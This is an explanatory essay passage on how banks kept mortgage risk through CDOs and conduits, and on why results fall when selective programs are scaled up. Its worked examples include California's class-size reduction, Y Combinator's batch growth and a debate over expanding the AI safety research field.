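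The same securities also appeared in many CDOs. A CDO could take on a security's risk without owning it by selling credit default swaps, so the combined exposure of several CDOs could exceed the security's value. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime securities appeared in CDOs 36,901 times. The securities were worth $64 billion, but the CDOs' exposure to them totaled $140 billion.

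An investor who bought tranches of five CDOs from five different banks might have bought the same mortgage risk five times. Investors as a group lost less than $420 billion, though, because some of that total came from credit default swaps. When a CDO lost money on a swap, whoever had bought the protection gained the same amount, so some of the money went to people who had bet against the housing market, such as John Paulson.

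### The banks that kept the top tranches

Hardly any of the CDO tranches rated below AAA reached investors outside the CDO business. Other CDOs bought most of them, and the banks that created the CDOs generally kept the rest. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and Morgan Stanley also kept the most senior tranches, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank passed the risk to firms like AIG.

These holdings are evidence of what the banks believed. If banks had knowingly sold bad CDOs to shed their own risk, the worst ones should have come from the banks that were betting against the market. Cordell and colleagues compared banks' CDOs after allowing for differences in their contents and dates. The worst performers came from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, all of which lost heavily on CDOs themselves. Citigroup wrote off about $34 billion and UBS about $22 billion. CDOs from Goldman Sachs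 and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, did not perform worse than smaller firms' CDOs by a statistically significant amount.

This is fairly good evidence that many banks misunderstood the risk, but a bank's losses do not prove that its traders did not understand it. They may have knowingly accepted the risk for their bonuses, as Raghuram Rajan implied when he warned about pay.

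### Sold loans with a guarantee attached

Banks also kept risk they appeared to have passed on. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, companies that banks set up to buy loans and securities. A conduit typically held assets due to be repaid in three to five years. It paid for them by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt usually due within 30 days. Its buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted very safe investments.

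A conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. To reassure buyers, its bank usually promised to repay maturing paper in full if nobody would buy the new issue. The most common promise, a "liquidity guarantee", did not apply if the conduit's assets had defaulted. But banks defined default so that the paper almost always came due before the assets counted as defaulted. A worried investor could wait a few weeks, collect the full amount and leave the bank with the assets.

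Regulators nevertheless treated these guarantees as much less risky than loans. US rules required 90% less capital for assets covered by a liquidity guarantee than for assets on the bank's own books. If a bank normally needed $8 of capital for every $100 of loans, it needed only 80 cents after moving them to a conduit, even though it would still bear almost any loss on them.

Acharya and colleagues argue that banks set up conduits largely to reduce the capital they had to hold. Growth in conduits stalled after 2001, when regulators were considering higher capital requirements, and resumed in 2004 after they decided against a large increase. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not let banks use conduits to reduce their capital, banks did not sponsor them.

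By July 2007, conduits had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors refused to renew, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

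The investors who left lost very little. Only 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 defaulted by the end of 2008, and everyone with a liquidity guarantee got their money back in full. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of paper outstanding at the start of 2007, compared with the bank's $91 billion of capital.

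Not all of these losses came from mortgages, because conduits also held company loans, unpaid customer bills and other assets. The estimate also depends on the assumed loss rates. The evidence on who bore the losses is stronger. When the crisis began, shares fell further at banks with larger conduits relative to their capital, as one would expect if shareholders knew that the guarantees were binding.

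The IMF had said that banks were resilient partly because credit risk had been dispersed, but in these conduits the banks had kept the risk and dispersed only the funding.

### Two banks and two assets

Suppose banks had sold their loans without any guarantees and used the money to buy loans from one another. Each bank would own a more varied set of loans, but all of them would own much the same set. Wagner's *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010) shows that this kind of diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but makes institutions more likely to fail together.

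A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose two banks have $100 million of assets each, and a bank fails if it loses $20 million or more in a year. There are two kinds of asset, with independent results. In any year, each kind has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value, a 20% chance of losing 10%, and a 70% chance of losing nothing.

If each bank holds only one asset, different from the other's, a bank fails when its asset loses 30%. If they swap half their assets, a 30% loss on one asset costs each bank only $15 million, and both survive as long as the other asset holds its value. But if the other asset also loses 10%, each bank loses $20 million and both fail.

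| | A given bank fails | Both banks fail | At least one bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds a different asset | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Each holds half of both | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The swap halves each bank's chance of failure but makes a double failure five times as likely. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much worse a double failure is. Suppose a single failure costs the public $10 million, since the surviving bank can take over the other's customers. If a double failure costs $20 million, the swap reduces the expected cost from $2 million a year to $1 million. If a double failure stops lending and costs $100 million, the swap raises the expected cost from $2.8 million a year to $5 million. The swap breaks even if a double failure costs $45 million.

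Each bank has good reason to agree to the swap in either case, because it considers its own survival and not the extra cost to the public when both banks fail. *Inefficient diversification* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where failing banks are costly to liquidate. Wagner finds that if joint failures are costly enough, society may be best served by very little diversification.

This result shows what can happen, but it does not measure how much diversification contributed to the crisis. Diversification is also not harmful in every model. In *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System Based on Multiple Interconnections*, the banking system is riskier when banks put more of their assets into a single market. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, suggest why results differ. In their models, diversification helps against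 ordinary shocks but becomes harmful once about 2% of shocks come from a distribution in which extremely large ones are relatively common. A nationwide fall in house prices was plausibly a shock of that size.

Similarity between banks can also have advantages. *The broadening of activities in the financial system* (2006) points out that banks with similar assets have less need to share risk with one another, so they suffer less when arrangements for sharing it work badly.

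### When the risk leaves the banks

The case for dispersion is much stronger when the buyers are not other banks. In the example, suppose each bank sells half of its asset to pension funds and keeps the proceeds in cash. Each bank can then lose at most $15 million, so neither ever fails. The assets still lose as much as before, but the pension funds bear half of the loss. Pension funds generally hold investments for decades and borrow little, and their members cannot all withdraw their savings at once.

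The benefit disappears if the bank promises to cover the pension funds' losses, because it then has as much at risk as before the sale. If each bank instead spends its cash on half of the other's original asset, the chance that both fail returns to 5%. And if the buyer is a hedge fund that borrowed most of the purchase price from the same two banks, a large enough loss will fall on the banks when the fund cannot repay them.

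Conduits provide some evidence that a real sale moves losses to the buyer. About a quarter of their paper had weaker guarantees, and some investors in that paper lost money when the assets fell in value. The losses were small, but they fell on people outside the sponsoring banks, as the defenders of securitization had said they would. Kohn was therefore right that risk could move to people willing to bear it, but the banks' conduits and CDO holdings were a poor test of his argument because the banks had kept so much of the risk.

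## Does the lesson hold for other selective decisions that are scaled up?

A lender that approves many more borrowers based on the record of its first ones is predicting how people it has not yet selected will behave. Employers, research funders and start-up investors make the same kind of prediction when they expand because of past results. Those results come from the candidates they chose first, who may have been the best available.

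Suppose a foundation supports 100 candidates and 30 of them succeed. It then supports the next 300 on its list, expecting 90 more successes. If only 10% of those candidates succeed, it gets 30, and its success rate over all 400 falls to 15%.

The expansion may still have been worthwhile, because the foundation has twice as many successes as before. It depends on what a success is worth. If each candidate costs $10,000, these are the results:

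| Value of one success | First 100 candidates | Next 300 candidates | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Gain of $0.5 million | Loss of $1.5 million | Loss of $1.0 million |
| $80,000 | Gain of $1.4 million | Loss of $0.6 million | Gain of $0.8 million |
| $120,000 | Gain of $2.6 million | Gain of $0.6 million | Gain of $3.2 million |

At $80,000, the foundation comes out ahead overall but would have done better to stop at 100. It will notice this only if it keeps separate figures for the next 300.

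### When the success rate holds up

Expansion lowers the success rate only if the original ranking was better than chance. Suppose 60 of the 400 candidates would succeed with support. A perfect judge would put all 60 in the first 100, so the success rate would be 60% for that group and zero for everyone else. A judge who picked at random would get about 15 successes from each hundred. So the better an organization is at picking winners, the more its early success rate overstates how well the candidates it passed over would do.

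*The Economics of Scale-Up* (Davis, Guryan and colleagues, 2017) examines SAGA, a tutoring program in Chicago's public schools that ranked its tutors when it hired them. The researchers randomly assigned students to tutors and found that the lower-ranked tutors taught just as well as the higher-ranked ones. SAGA could probably have hired further down its list without lowering the quality of its teaching.

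They also propose a way to find this out before expanding. A program that needs 10 tutors now, but might need 100 later, would normally hire the top 10 applicants. Instead, it could rank 100 applicants and hire 10 at random. Their results would give an estimate of how well 100 tutors would do, for little more than the cost of the small program.

A lender could run a similar test by approving a random sample of the applicants it would usually reject. In 2004, this test would have shown how those people repaid while house prices were rising, but not how they would repay after prices fell.

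The success rate can also stay the same if many good candidates had not applied before. If publicity attracts 1,600 applicants instead of 400, with the same share of promising ones, the foundation can support 400 of them and still accept only one in four. If it chooses equally well, 30% should again succeed. More applicants alone don't guarantee this, because the new ones may be weaker.

Judging more applicants equally well takes more staff. If two people spent an hour on each of the 400 applicants, the foundation would need eight people to do the same for 1,600, or the original two would have only 15 minutes for each. The six new interviewers would also have to judge as well as the first two. Subprime lenders faced a similar choice, and they appear to have collected less soft information as they grew.

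Sometimes a success rate falls because the early results were lucky. If 20 foundations each support 100 candidates, and every candidate has a 20% chance of success, the best record among the 20 will typically be 27% or 28%. If donors then give that foundation the money to expand, its success rate will probably fall toward 20%, even though its candidates are no worse than before.

### California's smaller classes

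Tennessee's STAR experiment randomly assigned 11,600 young students and their teachers to small or larger classes, so small classes were as likely as larger ones to get a good teacher. Cutting class sizes by a third raised test scores by 0.15 standard deviations, according to Davis and colleagues.

Partly because of these results, California decided in 1996 to cut kindergarten through third-grade classes from about 30 students to 20. The policy cost more than $1 billion a year and created 25,000 teaching jobs in its first two years. Schools filled many of these jobs with people who had never taught or who lacked full certification. Some experienced teachers also left schools in poor areas for new jobs in richer ones.

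Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, estimated the effects of both the smaller classes and the new teachers. Ten fewer students in a class raised math scores by about 0.10 standard deviations, measured across school averages, and having a first-year teacher rather than one with at least two years of experience lowered them by the same amount. So on average, a student who moved into a smaller class with a first-year teacher gained nothing in math.

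Most students did not get a first-year teacher, however. Even in the 1997–98 school year, only 12% of second- to fourth-grade teachers were in their first year. Jepsen and Rivkin combined their estimates with the actual changes in California's schools to calculate the overall effect on math scores, in standard deviations:

| | All schools, by 1997–98 | High-poverty, high-minority schools, by 1997–98 | All schools, by 2001–02 |
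|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +0.126 | +0.114 | +0.172 |
| Less experienced teachers | −0.007 | −0.009 | −0.001 |
| Fewer certified teachers | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| Total | +0.116 | +0.099 | +0.167 |

The change in teachers canceled about 8% of the benefit at first, and 13% in the poorest schools with the most minority students. By 2001–02 it canceled only about 3%, because the share of first-year teachers had fallen to 6%. An earlier draft, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, made the stronger claim that worse teaching had fully offset the benefit in some schools with mostly black students.

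Davis and colleagues put California's gains at one-third to one-half of Tennessee's and attribute the difference to the new teachers. But on Jepsen and Rivkin's figures, measured changes in teacher experience and certification explain very little of that gap. Teaching could have become worse in ways these two measures miss, so Jepsen and Rivkin tested whether new teachers were less effective in years when schools hired more of them. They found no consistent pattern, but their test scores begin in 1997–98, after the largest wave of hiring.

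Los Angeles tripled its hiring of elementary teachers with no fall in their average effectiveness, according to *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job* (Gordon, Kane and Staiger, 2006). Many of the recruits lacked certification, but certification hardly predicted how much students learned. The gap in effectiveness between a 75th-percentile teacher and a median one was about five times the gap between the average certified and uncertified teacher. It also seems that many capable people had never applied. Teach for America, which recruits people without traditional teacher training, had 17,000 applicants for 2,000 places in one year.

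Dieterle (2015), in *Class-size Reduction Policies and the Quality of Entering Teachers*, points out that the Los Angeles records linking students to teachers began several years after the policy did, when some of the weakest recruits might already have left. He studied another, unnamed state with records from before and after its own cut in class sizes. Hiring rose by up to 62%, and the new teachers were modestly worse in their first year than earlier recruits. After three or four years the difference was negligible, largely because the worst teachers had quit.

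Quality fell just as much in schools that did not have to shrink their classes, presumably because all the schools hired from the same pool of candidates. A study that only compared the two groups of schools would have missed the decline.

The teaching evidence therefore only partly supports the idea that rapid expansion lowers quality. Quality fell, but not by much or for long. Schools also had an advantage over mortgage lenders, because a weak teacher may leave after a year or two, while a lender cannot take back a loan when the borrower turns out to be riskier than expected.

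### Why results shrink after a trial

Researchers who study public programs call the drop in results between a trial and the full program the "voltage effect". *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) traces it to weak statistical evidence, unrepresentative participants and changed circumstances.

Some programs look good in a trial by chance. Suppose researchers test 100 programs, of which only 10 work. Their trials detect 80% of the programs that work but also pass 5% of those that do not. On average, 8 effective programs and 4.5 useless ones will pass, so a program with a successful trial has a 64% chance of working. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that governments wait to scale up a program until that chance is at least 95%. In this example, a second successful trial would raise it to about 97%. They also argue that competition among researchers makes the problem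 worse, because the most impressive of many results is especially likely to be partly due to luck.

The participants in a trial may also differ from the people the program later serves. Researchers have an incentive to choose people who will benefit most, since leading journals are more likely to publish large effects. People who expect to benefit also need less payment to take part. Fortified salt reduced anemia in early studies that specifically recruited adolescent women, but a later study of a broader population found no effect. This difference is the closest parallel to the mortgage models, which were based on borrowers whom lenders had accepted before the boom.

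Even with the right participants, a program may change when it is scaled up. After its class-size experiment, Tennessee gave its poorest school districts money to reduce class sizes. Average class size there fell only from 26 to 25, and test scores did not improve. Mortgage lending may likewise have changed the conditions it depended on, if new borrowers helped push up house prices.

Larger programs sometimes do better than small ones. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a program for improving student behavior that became cheaper per school as states developed their own trainers and coaches. Their theory allows programs to do either better or worse as they grow. In List's model in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (2026), however, policymakers who simply extrapolate from pilot studies systematically expect too much.

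### A thousand start-ups at a time

Y Combinator, a Californian investment firm, gives start-ups a small sum and about three months of coaching in return for a share of each company. Its first batch, in June 2005, had 11 companies. By the summer of 2021 a batch had more than 400, and the firm's president, Geoff Ralston, was talking about 1,000. In Newcomer's *Y Combinator = Growth*, he predicts that a batch of that size would have "the same percentages of success".

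Ralston said Y Combinator still funded only a small percentage of new start-ups, and that growth would weaken it only if it began to accept worse founders and companies. He thought it would need to hire at least ten more people with the same passion for start-ups. Remote work had also made coaching faster, and he could now hold ten meetings before eight in the morning.

These answers reasonably address unfunded talent and the capacity to handle more companies, but a small share of all start-ups could still include most of the good ones. The important comparison is between the next 600 companies and the first 400.

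Ralston's predecessor, Sam Altman, had said that Y Combinator could judge founders in a ten-minute interview and that, as far as he knew, it had never made a big mistake at that stage. If its judgment is that good, the next 600 should be worse, unless many strong founders had not applied. Altman also said Y Combinator had far more qualified applicants than it could fund. If so, the next 600 might be nearly as good, but then its final choices among qualified founders must add little.

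Hoffman quotes these remarks in *Approval Extraction Advertised as Production*, a critique of how Y Combinator selects people. Hoffman argues the firm favors people who are good at passing tests and eager for approval. For example, Altman once measured how quickly founders answered his emails and found that the best took minutes while the bad ones took days. Hoffman thinks replying quickly, like performing well in a ten-minute interview, shows attentiveness to the person judging rather than careful thought about a product.

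After admitting founders, Y Combinator coaches them for another test, Demo Day, when they present their companies to investors. Its co-founder Paul Graham told *The New Yorker* that the coaching helps "the bad founders look indistinguishable from the good ones". Investors on Demo Day have a problem like that of a lender when brokers have cleaned up applicants' credit reports.

Hoffman's essay relies mostly on what Altman and Graham have said about themselves, and the ability to respond quickly may help someone run a company. The essay identifies a way selection could go wrong, but it does not measure how often Y Combinator picks the wrong founders. Hoffman is also criticizing who gets in rather than how many, and would like Y Combinator to fund more companies that look unpromising to investors.

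### The dispute in AI safety

People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, disagree about whether their field can grow quickly without getting worse. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that it can. Its author helps run MATS, a program that pairs trainee researchers with mentors. The author says that most smart people do not yet work on AI safety, so growth need not lower average quality. If too many weak candidates arrive, funders and advanced programs can keep their standards high. The author expects a larger field to achieve more even if average quality did fall.

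One critic replied in the comments that people who fail to get in stay around and learn to look like what funders want, which makes every method of evaluation less reliable. The critic also thought that the typical MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts. The author answered that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. The critic would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to game the process.

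Part of the disagreement is about what counts as quality. The author pointed to technical skill, while the critic cared more about whether participants understood why AI might be dangerous, so they could both be right about the trend. Another commenter had a simpler explanation, which was that the people who had been interested in AI safety for years had already joined the early cohorts.

### Capped and uncapped gains

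A worse average is much more dangerous for a lender than for an investor in start-ups, because even the most reliable borrower won't pay more than the agreed interest to make up for other borrowers' defaults. The lender in the earlier example earns $3,000 a year on each loan and loses $40,000 on each default, so it breaks even when 7.5% of its borrowers default. With 10,000 borrowers who default 5% of the time, it expects to make $10 million a year. If it adds 10,000 who default 15% of the time, it expects to lose $30 million on them, leaving it with an overall loss of $20 million.

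Y Combinator's gains have no such limit. At the time of Ralston's prediction, it invested $125,000 in each company for a 7% stake, so another 600 companies would cost $75 million. A 7% stake in one company worth $1.1 billion would cover that, even if the other 599 failed. Later investors usually reduce an early investor's share, but even if they halved it, one company worth $2.2 billion would be enough. Newcomer therefore thinks growth would probably be profitable even if it lowered the average quality of the companies.

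Graham made the same argument in an essay that Hoffman quotes. The biggest winners might return 10,000 times the investment, so Y Combinator could fund a thousand failures for each one and still end up with ten times its money. He calculated that Y Combinator would be taking the right amount of risk if only 30% of its companies could raise significant funding after Demo Day. The actual figure was well above that, and he admitted that he could not bear to let it fall so low.

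A lender could go broke lending to people with an 85% chance of repaying, while Y Combinator could get rich funding companies with a 0.1% chance of spectacular success. An investor like Y Combinator may lose more by rejecting one extraordinary company than by accepting hundreds of bad ones.

However, it would be hard to tell whether Ralston's prediction had come true. If one company in 1,000 becomes a huge success, a batch of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. If each company's chance were half that, a batch would contain none about 61% of the time. One disappointing batch would therefore be weak evidence, and it takes years to find out which companies in a batch have succeeded. Fundraising results arrive sooner, but Graham thought they were misleading about whether a batch contained a big winner.

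Shared risk factors still matter. Hoffman's essay describes Castle, a security company that impressed investors on Demo Day with its growing number of accounts. About 40% of those accounts belonged to other Y Combinator companies. If investors stopped funding start-ups, companies like these could lose their funding and their customers at once. An investor who has used only their own money can lose no more than they put in, but a mortgage lender that has borrowed most of its funds can go bankrupt in a similarly bad year.

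Growth may also harm the candidates who would have been selected anyway. Newcomer notes that investors might pay less attention to Demo Day if the average company seemed worse, and some had already told him they were following Y Combinator less closely. A strong company might then find it harder to raise money because it belonged to a larger batch. Extra successes would have to make up for that harm as well as the money spent on failures.

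The argument from rare successes is weaker for AI safety than for start-ups, because a bad recruit can do more damage than wasting a grant. One commenter on the MATS essay helped recruit people at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020. Their most obvious effect on any participant was to persuade someone with little interest in AI safety to work on it. A few months later, that person took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable.
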